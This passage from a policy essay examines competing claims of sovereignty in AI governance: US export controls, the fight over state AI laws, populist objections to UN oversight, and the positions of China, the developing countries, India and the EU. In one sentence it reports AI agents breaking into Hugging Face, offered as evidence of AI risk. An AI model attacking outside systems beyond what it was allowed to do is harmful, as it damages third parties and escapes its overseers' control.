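The administration also had to offer something to countries that feel powerless in AI. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as a country owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of its people while charting its own national course. The country would buy the best parts of the AI stack (the layers from energy and chips up to models and applications) and keep the infrastructure and sensitive data within its borders, while its own companies developed parts of their own. He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country.

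He presented several programmes to support this. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the technology packages that America exports to them. The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank for countries that struggle to adopt AI, and the Peace Corps will send technically trained volunteers.

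Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, took the argument further that June in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026). He attacked the idea, which he attributed to the UN, that every country needs its own computers, data and models. He argued on economic grounds that companies that copy an existing product enter a crowded market and see their profits shrink towards nothing, while companies that make something new have no competitors for a time. If forty governments each pay for a national model, he said, they will get forty small copies of last year's technology, in markets too small to support even one. He used "innovation sovereignty" to mean the ability to create what does not yet exist.

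Helberg's main example was 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States had no leading domestic company that made the core equipment. Rather than build one at great expense, American companies bought the equipment from trusted allies and concentrated on the cloud services and software that use the networks. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau added that companies should do the innovating because they, not governments, had built the American frontier, IANS reported.

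Helberg is probably right that most countries would waste money by trying to rebuild everything. But a government may want its own model, even a second-rate and unprofitable one, as insurance against a foreign supplier cutting it off. His 5G example is also less reassuring for a small country than for the United States, which could buy from several allies and was powerful enough that none of them was likely to threaten its supply.

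Kratsios promised to help partners build national champions and sovereign models, while Helberg mocked governments for wanting them. The two positions could be compatible if the partners' companies added to the American stack without replacing it. That would leave the most valuable layers under American control, and Helberg said that American firms would keep the large profits at the frontier.

### Dependence on American suppliers and export controls

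Kratsios answered worries about dependence by saying, "They build it; it's yours." He promised that American companies would minimise the risk of hidden backdoors, and said that the United States was not seeking to lock customers in to one vendor. How far ownership protects a buyer depends on the layer of the stack. If a supplier leaves, a country that has downloaded an open model's weights and runs it in its own data centre can keep using it, while one that rents access to a model on the company's servers cannot. Helberg himself wrote that a model will be obsolete within the year, so even an owner has to buy again to keep up.

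The best reply is that waiting may be worse. A country that waits for a complete stack of its own will fall behind and still depend on foreign chips. If it adopts American systems now, it can train engineers and build companies that give it more choice later. This is a reasonable bet for many governments, provided they write the promises about ownership and changing suppliers into their contracts.

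Export controls are harder to fit into the theory. Since 2022 the United States has required licences for certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology. An official in Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from selling these chips to a customer in a third country, and neither the seller nor the buyer can vote that official out. Bolton and Rabkin had a very similar objection to international bodies.

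The administration could answer that a country may set conditions on the use of its own technology and that others are free to refuse it. That is fair, but other countries are less free to refuse when there is no comparable product, and Kratsios told his audience that American chips were many times more advanced than the alternatives. The repeal of the diffusion framework helped India, but it also showed that India's access to chips can depend on who wins an American election.

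### The conflict with AI laws made by American states

Two months before Kratsios said in Delhi that AI governance must be local, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called for one national standard, "not 50 discordant State ones". He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and deny the states that passed them part of their federal broadband money. The national standard he asked his advisers to draft would leave some matters to the states, including child safety and their own purchases of AI.

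An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and Congress had already declined to block state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them from a budget bill, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* The White House kept trying, and in June 2026 *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had offered to support federal online safety laws if Congress would block the states' AI laws.

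On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department also moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to PPC Land (2026), this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before any court had ruled on the suits. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

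Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) describes where the dispute stood at the end of November. In July the Federal Trade Commission had sought comment on a draft statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's when they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission lacks that power. Congress had not yet passed a statute. The leading House bill would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, wants to make it a minimum standard that states could exceed, and Democrats will control the House from January.

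The administration has a good reply to the charge of inconsistency. For Bolton and Rabkin, the political community that matters is the nation, which shares a constitution and an elected legislature. A developer in Texas may have to change a product because of a law passed in Colorado, where Texans cannot vote, but both states elect members of Congress. On this view, a national standard is more accountable than a state law that has effects across the country.

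However, accepting this reply means giving up the claim that governance must be local, since it treats the national level as the right one even when local voters want something else. The reply also supports only a law passed by Congress, not an agency's attempt to displace state laws without one. The complaint about fifty sets of rules also resembles the case for international standards, because companies that sell abroad face many more than fifty. Rabkin would answer that American states have a common legislature and the world does not. This difference is a strong argument against a global lawmaker, but a weak one against governments agreeing on the same tests.

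So far the administration has created little national law to replace the state laws it opposes. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence", its new official name for AI, and an accord with the industry. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Rabkin wanted legal authority to stay accountable to voters, but voters did not elect the companies that are party to the accord.

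## The populist argument that AI governance is elite overreach

Kratsios and Helberg spoke to governments, mostly about law and economics. On 22 September 2026, President Trump made a blunter case to the UN General Assembly. He rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and said that the people warning about AI had also warned about global warming. His argument is populist as political scientists use the word. In *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), Cas Mudde defined populism as the idea that society divides into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should express the people's general will.

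### Trump's General Assembly speech

In his UN address, Trump said that his country "totally rejects" any effort to build a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He accepted that every major technology brings challenges and said "we have to be careful", according to Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. But he would not "stifle growth" of something he considered bigger than the industrial revolution, and he described the field as a race that America was winning. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, could not find an official transcript that day and warned that press versions of the speech differed in places, though they agree on the main points.

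He also announced that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The new name could cause confusion, because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. Senator Bernie Sanders was about to introduce a bill to ban the development of such systems, and his bill would seem to ban all AI if read with the government's new term in mind.

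Trump was responding to proposals that other leaders had made openly, although his word "scheme" suggests a hidden plan. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General Guterres had called for "responsible pacing of AI" and more safeguards. *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (AFP, 2026) reports that before the meeting, the leaders of more than 20 countries had urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, though neither the United States nor China signed their appeal. Binding measures would limit what governments and companies may do, so Trump's objection had a real basis.

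Trump was much less hostile to control by his own government. Days before the speech, he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that, in what seems to be the same post, he wrote that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Trump did not reject the UN as a whole either. *Trump Denounces UN at Annual Address, but Claims It Has “Great Potential”* (Rykowski, 2026) described the speech as typical of a presidency that both supports and opposes the organisation.

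### Distrust of the people giving the warnings

Trump had attacked the UN's climate science in the same hall a year earlier. He called climate change "the greatest con job" and said that "stupid people" had made the UN's predictions, according to The National's *Trump lambasts friend and foe alike in UN address* (2025). In 2026 he extended the attack to AI, claiming that the same people who said "we'll all be dead in 12 years" now say that AI will kill everyone. The comparison implies that the AI warning is as false as the climate warning.

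Trump misdescribed the first warning. Borenstein traced the 12 years to a 2018 UN report, which said that the world was about 12 years from a lasting breach of the agreed limit of 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming. The report did not say that everyone would die. Studies now expect the breach within a few years, close to what the report predicted, and American government data show that the planet warmed by 0.45 degrees in the past 12 years. Trump could fairly have mocked Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for exaggerating in 2019, when she said that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. But she is a politician, so her remark is poor evidence about the scientists.

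The warnings about AI and climate change come mostly from different people, although Guterres and many politicians have warned about both. The best-known warnings about AI come from computer scientists and the heads of AI companies, none of whom wrote the climate report. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists, told senators that month that Congress had about a year to act, and heads of AI companies asked the Security Council for safeguards the day after Trump spoke.

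Even if Trump were right about the people and their record, his conclusion would not follow. Suppose someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% before hearing any warnings. If campaigners raise the alarm about every new technology, dangerous or not, their alarm carries no information and the estimate should stay at 5%. It should fall only if they warn more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones, which would be unusual even for very bad forecasters. People who completely distrust the campaigners therefore still have to look at the other evidence.

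Some of that evidence does not depend on trusting the UN or campaigners. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face even though it was bad publicity. Distrust matters more for predictions, because nobody can check them yet. A break-in by AI agents does not prove that AI could kill everyone, and most people have to rely on experts to judge whether it could. It is reasonable for them to ask what the experts have to gain, but they should ask this of both sides. The fears were called overblown by the chief executive of Nvidia, whose company sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models.

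Trump's comparison also treats two questions as one: whether AI is dangerous and whether international bodies should control it. Someone could believe all of Hinton's testimony and still think the UN is the wrong body to act on it. The computer scientist Henry Hoffmann told Borenstein that both Trump and Guterres, who had spoken of "killer robots", push people to pick a side. He thought the interesting debate was about which mechanisms would keep powerful autonomous systems under control.

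### Rules that voters cannot undo

A better populist argument holds even if the warnings about AI are true. AI is so technical that whoever writes the rules will depend on a small number of experts, many of whom work, or hope to work, for the companies the rules are meant to restrain. Voters can elect a legislature that repeals a national rule, but their country may have to leave a whole agreement to escape an international one. The experts and companies would then have made choices about jobs, prices and military power that ordinary people cannot reverse.

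Bolton made a similar complaint about campaigners at international conferences, but the populist version extends it to the regulated industry. This could happen under the training-run agreement because the technical body that sets the threshold would need people who understand how developers train the largest models, and only a few laboratories have much experience of that. Staff hired from those laboratories could lower the threshold to a level that their former employers could easily afford to comply with but small competitors could not.

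Like Rabkin's objection, the populist argument is strong against a body that can change the rules but weak against the UN's Panel and Dialogue. It also leaves out that, without any rules, company executives decide how powerful a model to build and when to release it, and voters did not choose them either. Some of those decisions are harder to reverse than a treaty. A state can withdraw from a treaty, but voters have no way to recall a model's weights once a company has published them and people have copied them.

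The demand for popular control might lead people to oppose an international regulator, to want tough regulation of AI companies, or both. American populists are divided on this.

### The division among populists

Trump and many of his supporters want American companies to build AI quickly and without global rules. They have support for this from venture capitalists who distrust effective altruism, a philosophy of doing good by careful calculation that has influenced much of the AI safety movement. The elite they oppose consists of UN officials, climate activists and people who worry about AI.

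Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief White House strategist, sees the AI industry as the elite. On his podcast he attacked the administration's pledge to put billions of dollars into AI infrastructure and called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*. In December 2025 he warned that expanding AI quickly with light regulation was a political trap that would unite the left and right against the president, as AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025) relayed from Axios. Trump supporters like Bannon feared that AI and robots would take the jobs of the working-class Americans who had elected Trump. By June 2026 Bannon's programme was running episode after episode against AI companies over copyright and lost jobs, Fortune (2026) reported.

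Bannon had also signed a short public statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Many AI scientists signed it too. The statement did not specify whether the ban should come from national law or a treaty, which probably made it easier for such different people to agree on it.

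The disagreement came into the open on 15 September 2026, when Bannon and Sanders appeared on the same stage in Washington at an event organised by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that both demanded more human control over AI and attacked the power of the industry. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. Bannon said that China should get no American technology and no chips, whether legally or on the black market.

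Sanders and Bannon were both responding to the risk that China may catch up if the United States limits its own companies and China does not. Sanders would have both countries stop, which requires a way for each to check on the other. Bannon would keep China too weak to take advantage, which requires no trust or inspectors. His solution lasts only as long as China can't make or smuggle enough good chips. After that, a country that restrained itself alone could not rebut the argument that it was losing the race. A quarantine would also make a later treaty harder to reach, because China would have less reason to cooperate with a country that was trying to shut it out.

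Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most important member of this camp in Congress. He told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that the way technology companies were developing AI threatened working people. Later that month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By October, Hawley's "populist push" was exposing a split with President Trump, whom he usually supports, according to Politico reporting relayed in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

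Like the training-run agreement, compulsory testing of this kind would let outsiders examine what companies are building, but the examiners would be American officials, answerable to a president and a Congress that Americans elect. Hawley's 2025 bill suggests that a populist can accept quite intrusive oversight of AI as long as it is national.

Mudde's work helps explain why the camps disagree so strongly. He called populism a "thin-centred" ideology because it offers little guidance on most policies and so has to be combined with another set of ideas, such as socialism or nationalism. Populists distrust the elite, but populism alone does not determine whether that elite is Guterres or Sam Altman. Sanders and Bannon denounce the industry in much the same terms, but Sanders wants a treaty and Bannon prefers a quarantine. Nationalism better explains Bannon's preference.

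Mark Copelovitch and Jon Pevehouse, in *International Organizations in a New Era of Populist Nationalism* (2019), likewise treated populism and nationalism as separate forces that had combined against international bodies. Populists object to these bodies because their officials are unelected experts, and nationalists object because they limit what a nation can do. If a president negotiated an AI treaty in public and Congress could end it, the treaty might overcome the populist objection, but a committed nationalist would probably still oppose it.

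### Peter Thiel on fear and world government

The most developed version of the fear that AI governance will end in global tyranny comes from Peter Thiel, an unlikely ally for populists. He is a billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to governments, and he helped finance JD Vance's Senate campaign. He explained this fear in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times.

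Thiel accepts that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI could be catastrophic, but he worries about what frightened people will agree to. He argued that because a dangerous AI built anywhere could threaten people everywhere, the natural remedy seems to be a single authority over all the world's computers, with enough surveillance to stop anyone from building one in secret. Such an authority would have no rivals, and people could neither escape it nor get outside help against it. Thiel, a Christian, puts this in biblical terms, saying the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising peace and safety. In private lectures that autumn, the Washington Post reported, he suggested that a modern Antichrist would be somebody like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A year later, Trump also paired climate warnings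 with AI warnings, but he did not frame them in religious terms.

Thiel's argument is better than Trump's because it would still work if the warnings were true. A permanent world tyranny might be as bad as many of the disasters it was supposed to prevent, and people do give up freedoms when they are afraid.

The weak step in the argument is the move from a shared danger to a single authority. States have limited nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections for more than half a century without creating a world government. The training-run agreement would at first cover only very large data centres, which a government can monitor without monitoring everyone's laptops. Thiel's fear becomes more plausible as algorithms improve, because the threshold might have to fall until a handful of chips could reach it, and inspectors would then have to look in far more places. Anyone proposing a treaty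 should be able to say how far the monitoring may go and what happens when it can no longer keep up.

The tyranny Thiel fears could also arise in other ways. Trump told the General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". If that is true, the winner of an unrestrained race might gain the kind of unchallengeable power that Thiel expects from a world state. Douthat raised a related objection in the interview, asking whether the surveillance and military technology Thiel has invested in would be useful to an Antichrist. Thiel said this was not what he thought he was doing.

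### Whether voters share the framing

Populist leaders say they speak for the people, but they may oppose international governance much more than the public does. Stefanie Walter's *The Backlash Against Globalization* (2021) reviews research on opposition to trade, migration and international institutions, and finds little evidence that the public has generally turned against them. The change was greater in politics, where parties and leaders had turned existing discontent into a major issue. On this account, a speech like Trump's could make voters who had never thought about AI treaties care about them.

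Many Americans share this distrust of AI. According to CleanTechnica's *What Do Steve Bannon & Bernie Sanders Have In Common?* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll found that people were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. Seven in ten expected it to cut jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. These findings fit Bannon's message much better than Trump's. But people who fear for their jobs may want retraining, a tax on AI companies or a ban, and the poll doesn't show whether they think any of these should be international.

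Gallup asked more directly about regulation in the spring of 2025, in a survey of 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to lead in AI. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. They preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans, so Trump's refusal to "stifle growth" was a minority view even in his own party, at least as Gallup worded the trade-off. The question was about American government rules. The survey also found more support for developing AI with a broad coalition of allies than for developing it alone, though this is different from support for an international agreement to limit AI.

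The parties are much further apart on the UN. Pew Research Center has found for years that most Democrats view it favourably and most Republicans do not. "Globalist scheme" is therefore an effective phrase for Trump to use with Republican voters, many of whom would accept rules for AI but dislike the UN, which he associates with such rules. Their answer to a pollster would probably depend on whether the question mentioned the rules or the UN. A Republican who would refuse to let the UN control American AI might well approve of Trump agreeing limits with Xi, although either arrangement could restrict American companies equally.

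## Sovereignty claims by China, developing countries and Europe

Most governments that invoke sovereignty over AI want the United Nations to do more about AI. Trump and Kratsios worry that foreigners will tell American companies what they may build, but other governments worry about those companies and about US officials who can order the companies to stop serving foreigners. In Krasner's terms, the United States is defending its Westphalian sovereignty, while the others are more concerned with controlling what crosses their borders and making foreign firms obey their laws.

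The United States gave other countries good reason to worry on 12 June 2026, when it moved on national security grounds to block people living abroad from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic abruptly suspended access to both models worldwide, and European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence. Tao and Sun (2026) relayed Reuters' account of these events in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

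### China's position paper

The next month China submitted a paper to a new UN forum on the security of information technology. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, defines digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose how it develops AI and whose AI products it uses. It says nobody should force a country to take sides. China complains that others have deliberately severed supply chains, and it opposes "over-securitization", technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements. The paper names no country, but American chip controls and coalitions like Pax Silica fit the description.

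China also says that private companies should not replace states in governing technology, that "small-circle governance" should not replace international governance, and that no country should impose its rules on others. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the first Global Dialogue on 6 July that the UN should be the "main channel", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

The complaint about imposed rules is partly justified, since American export controls also apply to foreign factories. But China has tried the same thing. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to export goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, and it suspended the rule a month later during a truce with Washington.

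China's version of sovereignty also protects governments better than it protects their citizens. The paper lists non-interference in internal affairs among the principles states should observe online. A government could use that principle to dismiss foreign criticism of its censorship. India's World quotes Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks China hopes to win developing countries over to a "state-centric governance vision of technology".

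### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

In a June 2026 white paper on global governance, the Chinese government (2026) urged countries to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel". On 16 July, it brought 29 countries together in Shanghai to sign an agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). UN Secretary-General Guterres attended, and China says the organisation supports the UN's work. In a critical report, the rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) noted that Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South".

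The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. South Africa, Kenya and four Central Asian states also signed, but no close Western ally did. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

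Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the founding agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. The organisation is to match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, help members build skills, encourage open-source development, and "align and coordinate" members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Its listed functions do not include inspecting data centres, licensing models or limiting what anyone may train.

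The organisation's Council makes decisions and must first seek consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, and the quorum is two thirds of the membership. If all 29 original signatories were members, 20 could hold a meeting and 14 votes could carry a decision. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so at first two countries might be able to decide for the organisation.

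Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. If so, its members could be bound by rules they had voted against, whereas the UN's AI Panel and Dialogue could not bind anyone. The verbs in WAICO's list of functions suggest milder powers, and a member can leave on a year's notice. Still, a government worried about outside control has more to examine in this agreement than in the Panel's mandate. Magliveras also points out that China alone devised the project and has so far carried it out.

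### Whether China would accept inspectors or limits

China's position paper contains one proposal that could restrict Chinese developers. Countries would establish global standards and a system for testing and assessing the risk levels of large AI models. Tao and Sun describe these as cybersecurity risks, which would leave out many of the dangers that worry safety researchers. The paper does not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed, and does not mention inspection.

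China has shown little interest in stopping or slowing AI development. It did not sign the September 2026 appeal for binding safety measures. That month, while Americans debated whether to slow AI down, China's foreign ministry said that spreading narratives of threat would only hinder governance, according to Última Hora's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026).

These positions do not rule out international oversight in principle. China has admitted international inspectors under the ban on chemical weapons, and its own regulators already check chatbots before companies offer them to the public. It might even gain from a limit on training runs, which would probably restrain the United States first because it has more computing power. Inspections would be harder to accept because they would reveal which chips Chinese laboratories own and how many, information useful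 to the American officials who enforce export controls. China therefore seems likely to accept common tests that it helps to write and that its own institutions carry out. These texts contain no public offer by China to accept foreign inspectors or a cap on its models.

### The Group of 77 and the fear of exclusion

The Group of 77, now a bloc of 134 developing countries, fears that others will write the rules and own the technology. When the United States forced the vote on the AI Panel in February 2026, Uruguay's representative expressed regret on behalf of the Group and China. According to the United Nations, she recalled the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

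The complaint about exclusion is well founded. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. Rules made in such forums can still affect countries that took no part. For example, a Kenyan company that sells AI in Europe has to follow the AI Act, which took its definition of AI from the OECD, although Kenya is not an OECD member.

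Developing countries also object to depending on foreign AI. Latin America and the Caribbean account for 14% of the world's visits to AI services but attract only 1.12% of investment in AI, according to a regional index cited in ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital durante la Asamblea* (2026). The companies and most of the computers are outside the region. A UN forum could give these countries a say over the rules but would not give them data centres, which is why China's offer of training and free models appeals to them. However, HRIC warns that Chinese models reflect political and ideological restrictions.

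Many developing countries want rules as well as technology. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* reports several such requests from September 2025. Namibia asked for a global standard to keep AI transparent and fair, and Guyana said that the world urgently needed regulation. Cuba wanted common UN norms as soon as possible and Saudi Arabia wanted international law on military AI. These were brief requests in general speeches that leave open who would enforce the rules.

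### India

India shares the Group's fear of dependence, but Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reported that India did not join WAICO, China's solution. Kapoor and Saad call India's position a conundrum because it has not yet developed sovereign AI capabilities but is wary of relying on anyone else's. India also has a border dispute with China, which would have made joining a body headquartered in Shanghai awkward.

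India has instead tried to become a place where others meet. It organised the February 2026 summit around three "sutras", or guiding principles, of people, planet and progress, which moved attention from the dangers of the most advanced models to access and public benefit. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) examines these principles and the summit's results. Not everyone from the global South wanted to move quickly. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* reported that Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, asked at the summit why the technology couldn't slow down.

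India relies on foreign technology companies more than its speeches about sovereignty suggest. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* points out that Google and Walmart lead the market on the country's celebrated digital payments system, and that foreign companies dominate the cloud services beneath it. This dependence weakens India's claim to offer an alternative to the American and Chinese models, but it also explains why the government keeps emphasizing sovereignty.

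India would probably resist any treaty that let today's AI leaders keep their most powerful models and stopped everyone else from building them. It has refused for decades to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds.

### Europe's digital sovereignty

For European governments, digital sovereignty means depending less on foreign cloud services, chips and models, and being able to enforce European law on the companies that supply them. France and Germany held a summit on the subject in Berlin in November 2025, and the European Commission plans to help pay for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres in Europe. These will probably run mostly on American-designed chips for years. Jacob Helberg's warning about governments that try to rebuild every layer themselves applies to Europe too, but the June suspension makes it harder to dismiss European worries about dependence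 as imaginary.

EU members pursue this sovereignty together, and they have already given up a great deal of national control to do so. Governments can adopt an EU law over a member's objection if 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, agree. The AI Act of 2024 is such a law, and parts of it resemble the hypothetical training-run agreement:

- Developers must notify the Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
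- The Commission can demand access to such a model to evaluate it, and can order a company to withdraw it from the European market.
- The Commission can change the threshold. The European Parliament or a qualified majority of governments can block the change, but a single government cannot.

A threshold that France had opposed could therefore apply to a French company. The Act differs greatly from a global treaty, however. EU members share a court and an elected parliament, and the Act regulates models offered in Europe without sending inspectors into data centres abroad. Member states have accepted delegated rule-making for commercial AI, but the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves the most sensitive uses under national control.

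The EU and its member states also support international rules. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join the Council of Europe's AI treaty (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). After the February vote, Spain's representative said that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. But foreign companies must follow the EU's AI Act to serve European customers, and their governments had no vote on it. China's objection to countries that impose rules on others therefore applies to the EU as well as to the United States.

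### Paraguay's vote with the United States

Paraguay does not seem to have publicly explained why it opposed the Panel's members, and the UN's account of the meeting includes no Paraguayan statement. The country's earlier record offers some clues.

Paraguay's President Santiago Peña told the General Assembly in 2023 that interference in national sovereignty had eroded trust among states, according to the United Nations. A year later he endorsed the Pact for the Future, the UN agreement that includes the Global Digital Compact. MercoPress' *Paraguayan President puts his country's Constitution ahead of international agreements* (2024) reports that he disagreed with some substantive parts and said Paraguay would apply it only in line with its constitution and laws. He also called multilateralism the most effective tool for solving global problems. His remarks show a general suspicion of UN texts,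 but he accepted the agreement that led to the Panel.

By late 2025 Paraguay was voting with Washington even when almost nobody else did. In October it was one of seven countries to vote against a resolution on Cuba. An analyst quoted in CiberCuba's *Analyst reflects on Paraguay's vote in the UN against Cuba* called this a break with decades of tradition. In November only the United States, Argentina and Paraguay opposed a text on disinformation, which passed by 169 votes to 3, according to *UN General Assembly Expands Global Censorship*, an article by the conservative advocacy group C-Fam. The American delegate criticised the text partly for promoting a "centralized globalized model" of AI regulation. The most likely explanation for Paraguay's vote on the Panel is loyalty to Washington, made easier by Peña's views on sovereignty. This is a guess based on Paraguay's other votes, and the vote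 is weak evidence that a second government had thought through the case against the Panel.

### Which of them would accept binding limits

None of these governments has published a list of the powers it would refuse, so the last column of the table is mostly inferred from what they have said and signed.

| | What threatens its sovereignty | Bodies it accepts | Powers it would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
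| China | Export controls, technological monopolies, rules made by small groups of countries | The UN and WAICO | Foreign inspectors in its data centres, outside interference in its domestic rules |
| Group of 77 | Exclusion from rule-making, dependence on foreign companies | The UN, where each state has a vote | Limits set without its members or that stop them from catching up |
| India | Dependence on either American or Chinese technology | UN bodies and summits, but not WAICO | A permanent division between countries that may build advanced models and those that may not |
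| European Union | Foreign suppliers that can cut off access or ignore European law | EU institutions, the UN and the Council of Europe | Outside control of military and national security uses |

Governments can support a UN role in AI governance without accepting binding limits. The members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which include China, India and Russia, have endorsed a central role for the UN in AI decision-making, but subject to their own priorities and domestic laws, according to the declaration in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Under that condition, each government could keep any law that conflicted with a UN decision.

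The training-run agreement would divide these governments. EU members would find the declarations familiar and could probably accept inspectors for commercial projects. Most developing countries could accept the whole agreement and give up almost nothing at first, because nobody on their territory trains models large enough to be covered, so their support would be weak evidence of how much control they would accept losing. A lower threshold could cover their universities and start-ups, so they would want votes in the technical body that set it.

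Giving each state one vote would cause trouble with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Developing countries could form a majority in a body that mainly restricted American and Chinese companies. The United States has already rejected far weaker arrangements. China praises equal votes in forums that can't limit its models, but has not said whether it would accept being outvoted in one that could.

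## The argument that shared rules protect sovereignty

Many supporters of international AI rules agree that sovereignty matters but think their opponents protect it badly. They argue that a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. They also argue that a state that refuses all shared rules may keep its formal freedom while foreign companies and governments decide how much danger its people face.

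### The Wimbledon case

The first argument comes from a dispute over the Kiel Canal. In March 1921 German officials refused to let the British steamship *Wimbledon* through. The ship was carrying munitions for Poland, whose war with Soviet Russia had barely ended, and Germany said letting it pass would breach German neutrality. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it. In January 1923 Britain, France, Italy and Japan took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

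Germany argued that neutrality was an essential part of its sovereignty, which a general promise about the canal could not take away. The Court disagreed. It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". Germany had to compensate the French company that had chartered the ship.

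On this principle, a government that promises to declare its large training runs remains as sovereign as before, although it has less freedom to act. The power to make binding promises is also useful, because a government without it could not offer to limit itself in exchange for a rival's restraint.

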